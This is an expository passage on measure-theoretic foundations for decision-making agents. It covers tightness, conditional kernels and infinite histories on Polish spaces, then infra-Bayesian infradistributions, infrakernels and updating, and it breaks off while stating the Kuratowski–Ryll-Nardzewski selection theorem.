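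Tightness also lets us approximate events by compact subsets. In any metric space, every Borel set contains closed subsets whose probability is as close as we like to its own. If the space is Polish, we can intersect such a closed subset with a compact set of probability close to 1, and the intersection is compact. The proofs below about conditional distributions and infinite histories use these compact subsets.

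### A space without completeness

An example of what can go wrong uses a subset S of [0,1] with inner measure 0 and outer measure 1, meaning that every Borel set inside S has length 0 and every Borel set containing S has length 1. The axiom of choice gives such a set. We list all uncountable closed subsets of [0,1] in a transfinite sequence, choose two new points from each in turn, and put one in S and the other outside it. Neither S nor its complement therefore contains an uncountable closed set. Every Borel set of positive length contains an uncountable closed set, so S and its complement both have inner measure 0 and hence outer measure 1.

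Tsirelson calls such a set a perforated interval. With the usual distance it is a separable metric space, and it carries a natural uniform distribution

P(S ∩ B) = length of B, for every Borel subset B of [0,1].

This is well defined because if B and B′ contain the same points of S, they differ only on a Borel set outside S, and every such set has length 0. Every compact subset of S is a closed subset of [0,1] that lies inside S, so it also has length 0 and therefore has probability 0 under P. Hence P is not tight.

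A space can lack completeness and still satisfy Ulam's conclusion. The rationals with their usual topology are not Polish, but every distribution on them is tight because some finite set of rationals has probability arbitrarily close to 1. *Topologies and measures II* (Fremlin, 2015) shows that every distribution on a subset of a Polish space is tight if and only if the subset is universally measurable. This means that, for every distribution on the larger space, the subset lies between two Borel sets of equal probability. Every Borel subset is universally measurable, so a standard Borel space whose topology is inherited from a larger Polish space satisfies Ulam's conclusion even if that topology is not Polish. The perforated interval is not universally measurable, because no such pair of Borel sets exists for the uniform distribution on [0,1].

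Completeness also affects whether an agent can simulate a distribution. Suppose a sequence of random variables on one probability space has distributions that converge weakly to P. *On a Problem in Measure-Spaces* (Varadarajan, 1958) proves that if the values lie in a complete separable metric space, then some random variable on the same probability space has distribution P. It also shows that this result can fail without completeness.

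The perforated interval S is an example. Splitting [0,1] into n equal intervals and putting weight 1/n on one point of S from each gives a distribution on S. As n grows, these distributions converge weakly to the uniform distribution P on S. An agent with a uniform random number generator on [0,1] can simulate each of them but not P. If a measurable function f from [0,1] into S produced P, then by Lusin's theorem f would be continuous on a compact set C of length greater than 1/2. The image f(C) would then be a compact subset of S with probability greater than 1/2, but every compact subset of S has probability 0.

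### Tightness for families of distributions

An agent that uses credal sets often needs a single compact set that has high probability under many distributions at once. A set of distributions is called tight if, for every ε > 0, some compact set has probability at least 1 − ε under every distribution in the set. Prokhorov's theorem states that a set of distributions on a Polish space is tight if and only if its closure in the weak topology is compact. For example, each point mass on the counts 1, 2, 3, … is tight on its own, but the set of all of them is not tight, and no subsequence of them converges weakly.

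Lototsky (2023) states that one direction of the theorem, that a tight set of distributions has compact closure, holds on any metric space. The converse needs stronger assumptions. Hirata's computer-checked proof of it, in *Prokhorov's Theorem*, assumes both separability and completeness.

The converse fails even on the rationals. Preiss (1971), in *Metric spaces in which Prohorov's theorem is not valid*, addressed whether Prokhorov's theorem holds for every separable metric space that is a Borel subset of its completion. *On Mazurkiewicz’s sets, thin σ-ideals of compact sets* (Pol and Zakrzewski, 2019) cites Preiss's proof that some compact sets of distributions on the rationals are not tight, although every single distribution there is. Whether the topology itself is Polish can therefore matter for an agent that uses credal sets, even when the measurable sets are standard Borel. The infra-Bayesian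 condition of compact almost-support is a similar tightness requirement for worst-case expectations.

Tightness also helps when observations are independent but their distribution changes, as with a drifting sensor. The empirical distribution is then naturally compared with the average of the distributions so far. Wellner (1981) proves that on a separable metric space, the distance between the two tends to zero with probability one if the sequence of averages is tight.

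Without tightness, the distance may not shrink. Suppose the i-th observation is 2i or 2i + 1, each with probability 1/2. The set of values seen so far has probability 1 under the empirical distribution but only 1/2 under the average distribution, so the two distributions stay at least 1/2 apart however long the agent observes.

### Conditional distributions

When the exact observation has probability zero, an agent can't update by division. It needs a kernel that assigns to each observation y a distribution μ_y over the unknown quantity x. If ν is the distribution of y, the kernel must satisfy

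P(x ∈ A and y ∈ B) = ∫_B μ_y(A) dν(y)

for all measurable A and B.

For example, let the true voltage have a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the voltmeter add independent normal noise with standard deviation 0.1. After a reading of 2 volts, the conditional distribution is normal with mean 2/1.01, or about 1.98 volts, and standard deviation about 0.0995. The formula for normal densities gives the kernel directly in this case, but the general theorem must also cover distributions without densities.

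For a single event A, the Radon–Nikodym theorem gives a conditional probability ρ_A(y) on any measurable space, but determines ρ_A only up to a set of observations with probability zero. If A and A′ are disjoint, the equation ρ_A(y) + ρ_A′(y) = ρ_{A∪A′}(y) may fail on such a set. With uncountably many events, these exceptional sets could together contain every y, so that no y is guaranteed to have consistent conditional probabilities.

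To solve this problem for Polish spaces, Gigli first chooses a countable family of events that generates the Borel sets and is closed under complements and finite unions. Finite additivity on this family involves only countably many equations, so they all hold outside a single set of probability zero. He then adds compact sets that approximate each event in the family from inside, and uses them to prove countable additivity. If a decreasing sequence of events from the family kept conditional probability above some ε > 0 at a given y, compact subsets of these events would have nonempty finite intersections, so some point would lie in all the events. The conditional probability of a decreasing sequence with empty intersection must therefore tend to 0. Together with finite additivity, this is enough to extend ρ to a distribution μ_y.

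The result involves only measurable sets, so it holds whenever x takes values in a standard Borel space. The proof can use the compact subsets of any Polish topology that generates those sets, and the result doesn't depend on which one we choose. The space of y can be more general. Gigli notes that its σ-algebra only needs to contain every singleton and be countably generated.

The kernel is unique except on a set of observations with probability zero. Two agents with the same joint distribution can therefore hold different beliefs after the same exact voltage reading if that reading has probability zero.

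The classical counterexample uses the perforated interval again. Let x be a point of [0,1], and enlarge the Borel σ-algebra by adding S as a measurable set. The measurable sets are now exactly those of the form (S ∩ A) ∪ (Sᶜ ∩ B), with A and B Borel and Sᶜ the complement of S. Give each such set the probability

m((S ∩ A) ∪ (Sᶜ ∩ B)) = (length of A + length of B)/2.

This is well defined because S and its complement both have outer measure 1. The agent observes y = x, but the observation space has only the ordinary Borel sets. For every Borel set A, the probability that x lies in both S and A is half the length of A. The conditional probability of S given y is therefore 1/2 for almost every y.

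Suppose there were a kernel of conditional distributions μ_y. For each interval with rational endpoints, μ_y would have to give it probability 1 if it contains y and 0 otherwise, for almost every y. There are only countably many such intervals, so for almost every y all the mass of μ_y would be on the point y itself. Then μ_y(S) would be 1 if y is in S and 0 if not, but we have just seen that it must be 1/2 for almost every y, so no such kernel exists.

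The enlarged σ-algebra still has a countable generating family, so the first step of Gigli's proof would work. But the second step fails because no subset of S that is compact in the usual topology has positive probability.

Standard Borel structure also lets an agent extend incomplete beliefs. An agent might have a distribution for the sum of two voltages but none for the pair. Fremlin states that, in a standard Borel space, any probability measure on a countably generated sub-σ-algebra extends to the full σ-algebra. At least one distribution for the pair therefore agrees with the agent's distribution for the sum, and there may be many.

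### Building an infinite history

In Kolmogorov's extension theorem, consistent distributions over finite histories determine the probability of every event that depends on finitely many steps. Extending these probabilities to a measure on infinite histories requires countable additivity. We must show that if A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ … are events that each depend on finitely many steps, and all have probability greater than the same ε > 0, then some infinite history lies in all of them.

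In Gigli's proof, we replace each event by a slightly smaller one that comes from a compact set of finite histories, losing less than ε of probability in total. Every finite intersection of these smaller events still has positive probability. By compactness, we can choose an initial stretch compatible with all of them, then a longer stretch that extends it, and so on. These choices give the required history. The result refers only to measurable sets, so it holds if each observation comes from a standard Borel space.

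The theorem fails on general measurable spaces. Using the axiom of choice, we can split [0,1] into disjoint sets T₁, T₂, …, each with outer measure 1. Let Sₙ be the union of Tₙ and all later sets, and let the n-th observation take values in Sₙ. Suppose that, for each n, an agent believes the first n observations all equal a single number x, which has the uniform distribution on Sₙ that we defined for the perforated interval. These beliefs are consistent across all n. A distribution on infinite histories that agreed with them would give probability one to the event that all observations are equal. But that event is empty, because the common value would have to lie in every Sₙ and no number does, so no such distribution exists.

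Ionescu-Tulcea's theorem avoids this problem by starting from kernels. It takes a distribution for the first observation and, for each later step, a kernel that gives the distribution of the next observation after every finite history. Exactly one distribution on infinite histories agrees with the first distribution and all the kernels. The theorem holds for any measurable spaces and requires no topology.

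The proof uses the kernels where Kolmogorov's uses compact sets. We start with decreasing events A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ …, each with probability greater than ε. For every first observation x₁, the kernels give a conditional probability of each Aₙ. These decrease as n grows, and their average over x₁ stays above ε. By dominated convergence, their limit has an average of at least ε, so the limit is at least ε for some x₁. We fix this x₁ and choose x₂ in the same way, then x₃, and so on. The resulting history lies in every Aₙ, because each Aₙ depends on only finitely many steps and still has positive conditional probability once we have fixed those steps.

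The equal observations above do not contradict this theorem, because they do not come from kernels. A kernel for the next step would have to repeat xₙ with probability one after almost every history. But if xₙ lies in Tₙ, the next observation cannot equal it. Since Tₙ has outer measure 1, the histories where this happens do not form a set of probability zero.

A policy and an environment are kernels, so by Ionescu-Tulcea's theorem they determine the distribution of an infinite history even if the action and observation spaces are not standard Borel. An agent whose beliefs are joint distributions over finite histories needs more structure, such as standard Borel spaces, which let it turn these distributions into kernels by conditioning and then apply the same theorem.

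| Result | Property needed | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Closed sets approximate events from inside | a metric | nothing further needed |
| "These two observations are equal" is an event | separability is sufficient | on a discrete space with more points than the real line, the product σ-algebra does not contain the diagonal |
| A countable list of finitely supported distributions approximates all distributions | separability | on an uncountable discrete space, no countable list is dense |
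| Empirical distributions converge weakly | separability, or a true distribution that lives on a separable part | the sampled points can have empirical probability 1 and true probability 0, if set theory allows such a distribution |
| Every distribution is tight (Ulam) | separability and completeness are sufficient | on the perforated interval, every compact set has probability 0 |
| Every compact set of distributions is tight | separability and completeness are sufficient | the rationals have compact sets of distributions that are not tight |
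| Conditional distributions form a kernel | standard Borel space for the unknown quantity | after adding S to the measurable sets, no kernel exists |
| Consistent finite histories extend to infinite ones (Kolmogorov) | standard Borel observation spaces | the observations would all have to equal a number that does not exist |
| Kernels determine the distribution of an infinite history (Ionescu-Tulcea) | any measurable spaces | without kernels, the Kolmogorov counterexample applies |

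## How does infra-Bayesian theory work on a Polish space?

On a Polish space, infra-Bayesian theory replaces compactness with compact almost-support, a form of tightness for worst-case expectations. As a result, an agent cannot be totally ignorant about a quantity that has no upper limit.

### Two forms of an infradistribution

Let X be a Polish space. A payoff is a bounded continuous function from X to the real numbers, and the distance ‖f − g‖ between two payoffs is the supremum of |f(x) − g(x)|. An infradistribution, in its functional form, is a function h that assigns each payoff f its worst-case expectation h(f) and satisfies five conditions.

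1. It is monotone: if f ≥ g everywhere, then h(f) ≥ h(g).
2. It is concave: h(pf + (1 − p)g) ≥ p·h(f) + (1 − p)·h(g) for every p in [0,1].
3. It is normalised: h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1.
4. It is Lipschitz: for some constant λ, |h(f) − h(g)| ≤ λ‖f − g‖ for all f and g.
5. It has compact almost-support, defined below.

Concavity reflects the value of hedging. In the lamp example, the bets on green and red have worst-case expectations 0.3 and 0.4, which average 0.35, but placing half of each bet pays 0.5 for certain.

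The set form is a set H of pairs (m, b), where m is a finite measure on X and b ≥ 0 is a constant added to the agent's payoff. Nature chooses the pair, so

h(f) = inf { ∫f dm + b : (m, b) in H }.

H must be closed and convex, and if it contains (m, b), it must also contain (m, c) for every constant c > b. The measures in H must all lie in one compact set of measures. The smallest b in H must be 0, and the smallest value of m(X) + b must be 1. A minimal pair is one whose constant cannot be lowered without leaving H. Credal sets whose distributions share a compact almost-support correspond to those H in which every minimal pair has a measure of total mass 1 and a constant of 0.

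The two forms are equivalent. Given h, we recover H as the set of all pairs (m, b) for which ∫f dm + b ≥ h(f) for every payoff f. Each pair defines an affine function of f that is never below h. Since h is concave and continuous, the Hahn–Banach theorem guarantees that for every payoff, one of these functions equals h at that payoff, so the infimum of these functions is h.

Each condition on h corresponds to a condition on H. Monotonicity ensures that m is a nonnegative measure. If m gave a negative integral to some payoff f ≥ 0, the affine function would fall without limit along f, 2f, 3f, … while h did not fall, so the affine function would end up below h, which is impossible. The Lipschitz condition limits the total mass of m, and compact almost-support places all the measures in a compact set.

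### How compact almost-support replaces compactness

A closed set B is a support of h if any two payoffs that are equal on B have the same worst-case expectation. It is an ε-almost-support if

|h(f) − h(g)| ≤ ε‖f − g‖ whenever f = g on B.

An infradistribution has compact almost-support if, for every ε > 0, some compact set is an ε-almost-support.

For a single distribution, any closed set with probability at least 1 − ε is an ε-almost-support, because the two payoffs differ only outside that set. Any one distribution therefore meets the condition by Ulam's theorem, which *The narrow topology on the set of Borel probability measures* states for all finite measures on a Polish space.

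The developers' main tool is a bound for payoffs that are close to each other on a compact set but may differ elsewhere. If C is an ε-almost-support and f and g differ by at most δ on C, then

|h(f) − h(g)| ≤ λδ + ε‖f − g‖.

To see this, let k(x) be the point nearest to g(x) in the interval from f(x) − δ to f(x) + δ. The payoff k is continuous and within δ of f everywhere, so the Lipschitz condition gives |h(f) − h(k)| ≤ λδ. It also equals g on C, and ‖k − g‖ ≤ ‖f − g‖, so the almost-support property gives |h(k) − h(g)| ≤ ε‖f − g‖.

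Suppose a voltage is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean that nature chooses from [−1, 1]. Whatever the mean, the interval [−4, 4] has probability at least 0.9986, so it is a 0.0014-almost-support. At high voltages, an error of 0.001 volts can change the payoff sin(v²) by almost 2. On [−4, 4], the same error changes the payoff by at most slightly more than 0.008. With λ = 1, the error therefore changes the worst-case expectation by less than 0.011.

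For any given payoff, Nature again has a worst choice, meaning a pair in H that attains the infimum. To see this, take a sequence of pairs in H whose values approach the infimum. Their measures lie in a compact set and their constants are bounded, so a subsequence converges. Its limit is in H because H is closed, and this limit attains the infimum.

A third consequence is that every infradistribution has a smallest support, the intersection of all its supports. This can fail without compact almost-support. For example, let h(f) be the limit inferior of f(n) for a payoff f on the counts. Changing finitely many values of f does not affect h(f), so every set {n, n + 1, n + 2, …} is a support. The intersection of these sets is empty, but the empty set is not a support because h is not constant.

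### Which beliefs the condition excludes

An agent that knows nothing about a point of X would use the worst-case value h(f) = inf f, because any point is possible. On the counts, this functional satisfies the first four conditions but not the fifth. Every compact set C of counts is finite, so it omits some counts. Let f equal 1 everywhere, and let g equal 1 on C and 0 elsewhere. These payoffs agree on C and are distance 1 apart, but h(f) = 1 and h(g) = 0, so C is not an ε-almost-support for any ε below 1. In the set form, H would have to contain every point mass on the counts, and no compact set of measures contains all of them.

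On a compact space the condition always holds, so inf f is an infradistribution. An agent can be totally ignorant about a brightness in [0,1] or a count that is at most a trillion, but not about a count with no upper limit.

As we have seen, the condition holds for the normal distributions with means in [−1, 1], but it fails if nature can choose any mean. Every compact set of voltages lies in some interval [−N, N]. Let f equal 1 everywhere, and let g agree with f on [−N, N] and fall to 0 by ±(N + 1). By choosing a large enough mean, nature can make the expectation of g arbitrarily close to 0, so h(g) = 0 while h(f) = 1.

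An agent that is unsure of the mean can still use a prior distribution over it, however wide, because the result is a single distribution, which is tight. The condition limits how far nature can move probability, but allows a given distribution to be arbitrarily wide.

The agent does not need a hard limit on the voltage either. If it knows only that the expected square of the voltage is at most 1, Markov's inequality implies that every possible distribution puts at most 1 per cent of its probability outside [−10, 10]. Knowing that the mean is 0 is not enough, because a distribution with mean 0 can put half its probability on K volts and half on −K for any K. For counts, which cannot be negative, an upper limit on the mean is enough.

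### Compact almost-support as continuity

The developers' first proof that the two forms are equivalent had a gap because it assumed that every continuous linear function of the payoffs is an integral with respect to a countably additive measure. This is true on a compact space but not on the counts.

The limit inferior is a counterexample to that step. It satisfies conditions 1 to 4, but no set of pairs represents it. Let fₙ equal 0 up to n and 1 afterwards. The limit inferior of each fₙ is 1, so every pair (m, b) in a representing set would satisfy ∫fₙ dm + b ≥ 1 for all n. Since m is countably additive, ∫fₙ dm tends to 0 as n grows, so b would have to be at least 1. The payoff 0 would then have a worst-case expectation of at least 1, but its limit inferior is 0. The original argument did not use compact almost-support where it was needed. That condition rules out the limit inferior, so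 the theory could be repaired.

In the repaired version, the basic requirement is continuity. Payoffs fₙ converge strictly to f if they converge uniformly on every compact set and a single number bounds them all. If measures μₙ also converge weakly to μ, then ∫fₙ dμₙ converges to ∫f dμ. The developers proved that a monotone, concave functional h with Lipschitz constant at most 1 and h(0) ≥ 0 is continuous in the corresponding topology exactly when it has a slightly weaker form of compact almost-support. In this form, the compact set may depend on how large the payoffs can be as well as on ε.

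Total ignorance about a count is still excluded, because it assigns each payoff its infimum, and the infimum is not continuous in the strict topology. If fₙ equals 1 up to n and 0 afterwards, then fₙ converges strictly to the constant payoff 1, but inf fₙ is 0 for every n.

The weaker form does admit some new beliefs. Suppose nature can choose any count n but must then pay the agent n, so that

h(f) = inf { f(n) + n : n = 0, 1, 2, … }.

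If f lies between −B and B, nature gains nothing by choosing a count above 2B, because the agent would then end up with more than f(0). The counts up to 2B therefore determine h(f) for all such payoffs. No finite set of counts determines h(f) for every B, because nature would choose a count outside the set if the loss there were large enough. So this belief fails the original condition but meets the weaker one.

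With the new definition, the infradistributions on a Polish space form a Polish space, so an agent can have infra-Bayesian beliefs about infra-Bayesian beliefs. In the counterpart to Prokhorov's theorem, a closed set of infradistributions whose values at the payoff 0 are bounded is compact exactly when its members share their compact almost-supports.

### Infrakernels and products

An infrakernel K assigns to each point x of X an infradistribution K(x) on another Polish space Y. K(x) describes what nature can choose once x is settled. The original definition requires K to meet three conditions.

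1. One Lipschitz constant works for all the infradistributions K(x).
2. If xₙ converges to x, then K(xₙ)(f) converges to K(x)(f) for every payoff f.
3. For every compact set of points x and every ε > 0, a single compact subset of Y is an ε-almost-support of K(x) for all x in that set.

For an ordinary kernel, the first condition always holds with constant 1. The second is that the distribution K(x) varies continuously with x in the weak topology. The third then follows from Prokhorov's theorem, because the distributions K(x) for x in a compact set form a compact set. For example, if a voltmeter's noise has standard deviation 0.1 and the true voltage lies in [−1, 1], the reading lies in [−1.3, 1.3] with probability at least 0.998. No bounded interval works for all true voltages at once, but the definition doesn't require one.

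We combine an infradistribution h on X with an infrakernel K by the semidirect product, written h ⋉ K:

(h ⋉ K)(f) = h(x ↦ K(x)(f(x, ·))).

We first find the worst case over y for each x and then the worst case over x. In terms of sets, nature also needs a measurable rule that picks a pair (m, b) from K(x) for each x.

The definition only makes sense if the inner worst case is a continuous function of x, and the proof of continuity uses all three conditions. Suppose xₙ converges to x. The points xₙ and x together form a compact set, so by condition 3 some compact subset C of Y is an ε-almost-support for all the corresponding infradistributions. The function f is uniformly continuous on the product of these two compact sets, so f(xₙ, ·) is close to f(x, ·) on C for large n. Condition 1 and the bound for payoffs that are close on a compact set then imply that K(xₙ) gives nearly the same value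 to both. Finally, condition 2 lets us replace K(xₙ) by K(x).

Suppose two lamps light up one after the other, each green or red, and nature chooses each one's probability of green from [0.3, 0.6]. The agent receives 1 if the colours match and 0 otherwise. If the first lamp is green, nature chooses 0.3 for the second, and if the first is red, it chooses 0.6. The probability of a match is then 0.3 after green and 0.4 after red, so nature makes the first lamp green with probability 0.6. The agent's worst-case expectation is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.34. If nature had to fix both probabilities in advance, with the lamps independent, the worst case would be 0.46.

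An agent that runs forever needs an infinite product. We can't apply h ⋉ K infinitely often in one go, so the developers approximate the payoff by payoffs that depend on finitely many steps. They choose a nonempty compact set Cᵢ for each step i and let

fₙ(x₁, …, xₙ) = inf { f(x₁, …, xₙ, yₙ₊₁, yₙ₊₂, …) : yᵢ in Cᵢ }.

They then evaluate fₙ with the first n steps of the product and let n grow. The limit does not depend on which compact sets they choose.

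An infimum over all possible later observations could be discontinuous, and then h could not be applied to it. For example, let the payoff from two voltages be the smaller of 1 and |v₁v₂ − 1|. Its infimum over all v₂ is 1 when v₁ = 0 and 0 for every other v₁. If v₂ must lie in [−5, 5], the infimum is the larger of 0 and 1 − 5|v₁|, which is continuous.

The infinite product needs the extra condition that K(x)(c) = c for every constant payoff c. Without it, further steps can change the value of a payoff that is already settled. Suppose nature can choose between a measure of total mass 1 and one of total mass 2, both with constant 0. A guaranteed loss of 1 then has a worst-case expectation of −2. If nature has the same choice at every later step, a loss of 1 at the first step has a value of −2 after one more step, −4 after two, and so on without limit.

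Under the extra condition, the infinite product agrees with the finite product on the first n steps, for every n. This result is the analogue for infrakernels of Ionescu-Tulcea's theorem for kernels, which requires no topology. The developers later weakened the condition. They now require each K(x) to have Lipschitz constant at most 1 and to give each constant c a value of at least c, and they allow a weaker form of continuity in x.

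### Updating on a likelihood

Masses other than 1 and added constants arise when an agent updates. Suppose a detector either beeps or stays silent, and then a lamp shows green or red. Nature chooses between two distributions, A and B. Under A, the detector beeps with probability 0.5, and after a beep the lamp is green with probability 0.4. Under B, these probabilities are 0.25 and 0.7. The agent hears a beep and considers a bet that pays 1 if the lamp is green.

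The update depends on the payoff g that the agent would have received if the detector had stayed silent. If g = 0, only the part of each distribution where the detector beeps matters. These parts have masses 0.5 and 0.25, and dividing both by 0.25 restores normalisation. If g = 1, the masses stay the same, but A gains a constant of 0.5 and B gains 0.75. To normalise, we subtract 0.5 from both constants, then divide the masses and constants by 0.5.

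| Payoff if silent | Pair from A | Pair from B | Worst-case value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | mass 2, constant 0 | mass 1, constant 0 | min(0.8, 0.7) = 0.7 |
| 1 | mass 1, constant 0 | mass 0.5, constant 0.5 | min(0.4, 0.85) = 0.4 |

When g = 0, the distribution that makes the beep less likely determines the value of the bet, and when g = 1, the one that makes it more likely does. The developers find the second choice more sensible for an agent that doesn't care what happens if there is no beep. In both cases, the updated agent ranks its remaining options exactly as it ranked the corresponding complete plans before the beep, so it has no reason to abandon a plan it made earlier.

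With continuous observations, the agent updates on a likelihood function L, a continuous function from X to [0,1] that gives the probability of the observation at each point. If f is the payoff after the observation and g the payoff otherwise, the combined payoff is Lf + (1 − L)g. The updated infradistribution is

h_L(f) = [h(Lf + (1 − L)g) − h((1 − L)g)] / [h(L + (1 − L)g) − h((1 − L)g)],

provided the denominator is positive.

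The updated infradistribution lives on the open set where L is positive. To show that this set is Polish, the developers start with a complete metric d on X, capped at 1, and define

d_L(x, y) = d(x, y)·min(1/L(x), 1/L(y)) + |1/L(x) − 1/L(y)|.

Suppose a light detector clicks with probability x when the brightness is x, so that L(x) = x on [0,1]. After a click, the possible brightnesses are those in (0,1]. For x < y the new distance is

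(y − x)/y + 1/x − 1/y = (y − x)(1 + x)/(xy).

The distance between 1/(n + 1) and 1/n under this metric is 1 + 1/(n + 1), so the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … is no longer Cauchy. The metric works like the earlier one for (0,1), but it stretches the space only near 0, and 1 stays in the space.

Now suppose the agent was totally ignorant about the brightness before the click, which is allowed because [0,1] is compact. With g = 0, the denominator is the infimum of x over [0,1], which is 0, so the update is undefined. Nature would choose complete darkness, where a click is impossible. With g = 1, the update is

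h_L(f) = inf { x·f(x) + 1 − x : 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 },

where the expression equals 1 at x = 0. If the payoff is the brightness itself, its worst-case expectation was 0 before the click. It is now 3/4, attained at x = 1/2.

Unlike total ignorance, this belief on (0,1] has compact almost-support. If two payoffs are equal on [ε, 1], their values of x·f(x) differ by at most ε times the distance between the payoffs. So the compact set [ε, 1] is an ε-almost-support.

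Leaving out the point 0 also lets the agent evaluate more payoffs. The function sin(1/x) has no limit at 0, so the original theory, which required that point, could not use it as a payoff. But x·sin(1/x) tends to 0 as x tends to 0, so the combined payoff is continuous on [0,1].

### Infra-disintegration

On Polish spaces, an ordinary distribution over pairs (x, y) always splits into a distribution of x and a kernel for y, but an infradistribution may not. Suppose two lamps can each be red or green. The first is green with probability 1/2, and the second either always matches it or never does, but the agent doesn't know which. In both cases the second lamp is green with probability 1/2, so a bet on it being green has a worst-case expectation of 1/2. A semidirect product would take the worst case separately for each colour of the first lamp. Since the second lamp could be red in either case,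 the bet would be worth 0.

The infra-disintegration theorem gives the weaker result that if a belief already has the form h ⋉ K, then its update has the form h′ ⋉ K′. For each x, K′(x) is the update of K(x) on the parts of L and g that concern that x. To evaluate h′ on a payoff f, we apply h to α(x)f(x) + β(x) and then shift and rescale as in the update formula. Here α(x) measures how likely the observation is given x, and β(x) is the worst-case value, given x, of the payoff that comes from the observation not occurring.

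In the light-detector example, K(x) makes the detector click with probability x. If the agent updates on the click with g = 1, then α(x) = x and β(x) = 1 − x, so h′ is the infradistribution h_L from before. The rule for updating on a graded likelihood therefore follows from the rule for events that either happen or don't. The theorem also covers an agent that has a belief about a hidden state and an infrakernel from states to observations, and updates that belief after an observation. The same method works when nature can choose the prior over hypotheses.

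K′ is defined only where α is positive, which is another open set. The K′(x) may also have no common Lipschitz constant, in which case K′ isn't an infrakernel in the full sense. For example, suppose g = 0 and nature can choose any click probability between x² and x. After a click, the masses range from 1 to 1/x, so the Lipschitz constant of K′(x) grows without limit as x approaches 0. The updated belief as a whole is still an infradistribution, because h′ scales down the contribution of x near 0.

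### Continuous or measurable maps

Restricting the theory to continuous maps excludes some ordinary devices. A switch that turns a lamp on when the brightness reaches 0.5 is a kernel but not an infrakernel, because its output jumps at 0.5. If all bounded measurable functions were payoffs, the agent could condition on any Borel event, such as "the brightness is at least 0.5". But H would have to include the finitely additive measures that the developers wanted to avoid, and they could no longer rely on standard results about countably additive ones. They thought the extension was probably possible if a problem required it, but they would have had to recheck every proof.

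The theory needs both compact almost-support and continuous payoffs to exclude measures that are only finitely additive. Every function on the counts is continuous, so our earlier example of such a measure has an expectation for every payoff, but compact almost-support excludes it. On [0,1], every measure has compact almost-support, so the continuity of payoffs is what matters. For example, a finitely additive measure can give total probability 1 to the points 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … and probability 0 to each of them. Its expectation for a continuous payoff f is f(0), so continuous payoffs cannot distinguish it from the point mass at 0. The indicator of the point 0 can, because its expectation is 0 under the finitely additive measure and 1 under the point mass. A theory with measurable payoffs would therefore need a further condition, such as countable additivity, even on a compact space.

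Infra-Bayesian theory allows an infrakernel K to be lower semicontinuous, so K(x)(f) may drop suddenly at a point x but may not rise suddenly there. We can include the switch by letting nature choose between "on" and "off" when the brightness is exactly 0.5. This lowers the agent's worst-case expectation only if nature can give that exact brightness positive probability. A worst case still exists, because a lower semicontinuous function attains its minimum on a compact space.

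The same choice arises in infra-Bayesian logic, but attempts to resolve it have been less successful so far. The maps have to support "and", "or", the quantifiers, and pullbacks, which turn a predicate about a map's output into one about its input. We have already seen that "and" is not continuous on [0,1], and pullbacks aren't continuous either. Suppose a rectifier turns an input v in [−1, 1] into the output max(0, v). The predicate "the output is 1/n" pulls back to "the input is 1/n". As n grows, these predicates approach "the output is 0" and "the input is 0", respectively. But "the output is 0" pulls back to "the input is in [−1, 0]".

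If we allow discontinuous maps, pullbacks no longer compose properly. Let one map send [0, 1/3) to 0, [1/3, 2/3) to 1/2 and [2/3, 1] to 1. Let a second map send [0, 1/2) to 0 and [1/2, 1] to 1. The first map sends the input 1/2 to 1/2, and the second sends that to 1, so this input does not satisfy "the final output is at most 1/2". Pulling this predicate back through the second map gives [0, 1/2), which we have to extend to [0, 1/2] because predicates must be closed. Pulling that back through the first map gives every input up to 2/3, including 1/2. Both maps are upper semicontinuous, so restricting the logic to upper semicontinuous maps does not solve the problem.

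| Maps allowed | What works | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | "or", "there exists" | "and", "for all" and pullbacks can be discontinuous |
| Upper semicontinuous | "and" as well | pulling back in two stages can differ from pulling back once |
| Measurable | "and", "or" and both quantifiers | the same problem with pullbacks |
| Lipschitz with constant 1, with enlarged predicates | "and" becomes continuous | "and" can still increase distances |

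In the last option, each predicate also contains measures near those it already has, which prevents an intersection from suddenly appearing. But two pairs of predicates at distance 1/2 can have intersections at least 2/3 apart, so "and" does not have Lipschitz constant 1. Constants larger than 1 multiply when maps are composed, and the researchers found that even a constant of 2 makes pullbacks fail to compose.

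The researchers also could not prove that pulling back along a measurable map is a measurable operation. They suspected this was connected to the fact that the image of a measurable set under a measurable map need not be measurable.

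## When can a best response be chosen measurably?

Suppose an agent sees a brightness x, takes an action a and receives the reward r(x, a). If x has distribution μ, the expected reward of a policy π is

∫ r(x, π(x)) dμ(x).

This integral makes sense only if x ↦ r(x, π(x)) is measurable. We can guarantee this for ordinary reward functions by requiring π to be measurable. But choosing a best action separately for each x may not give a measurable π.

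For example, suppose bets on green and red both give a reward of 1/2 whatever the brightness. Every policy is then a best response, including one that bets on green when x lies in the perforated interval S and on red otherwise. The immediate reward is constant, so its expectation exists. But if x is uniformly distributed on [0,1], the event "the agent bets on green" has no probability. If the next observation depends on the bet, that observation may have no distribution either.

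### Finitely many actions

With finitely many actions a₁, …, aₖ, the agent can take the first one in the list that has the greatest reward. It then takes a₂, for instance, exactly when r(x, a₂) > r(x, a₁) and r(x, a₂) ≥ r(x, aᵢ) for every later aᵢ. If each r(x, aᵢ) is a measurable function of x, the set of x where all these inequalities hold is measurable. The same is true for every other action, so the policy is measurable. This argument uses no topology on the observations, so it applies to continuous observations such as voltages as well as discrete ones such as bits.

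An agent can also choose a best response measurably from a countable list of actions if a best one always exists. If action n has reward 1 − 1/n, there is no best action, but the agent can take the first action whose reward is within ε > 0 of the supremum. The supremum of countably many measurable functions is measurable, so this policy is too.

An uncountable set of actions cannot be put in a list. Nature can face the same problem even when the agent has only two actions, because a credal set usually contains uncountably many distributions. If a lamp shows green with a probability between 0.3 and 0.6, nature can always find a worst case at one of the two endpoints. With three colours, however, the credal set can be a disc inside the triangle of all distributions, and any point on the disc's edge can be the only worst case for some payoff.

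### The Kuratowski–Ryll-Nardzewski theorem

A multifunction Γ assigns to each observation x a nonempty set Γ(x), such as the set of best actions. A selection from Γ is a function s with s(x) in Γ(x) for every x. The textbook section *Multifunctions and Their Measurability* also uses multifunctions to find a fixed point that varies measurably with a parameter.

Jureczko (2021), in *Remarks on the existence of measurable selectors*, describes the Kuratowski–Ryll-Nardzewski theorem as the classical sufficient condition for a measurable selection, and generalises it. The theorem assumes that each Γ(x) is a nonempty closed subset of a Polish space Y, and that

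{x : Γ(x) meets U} is measurable for every open subset U of Y.

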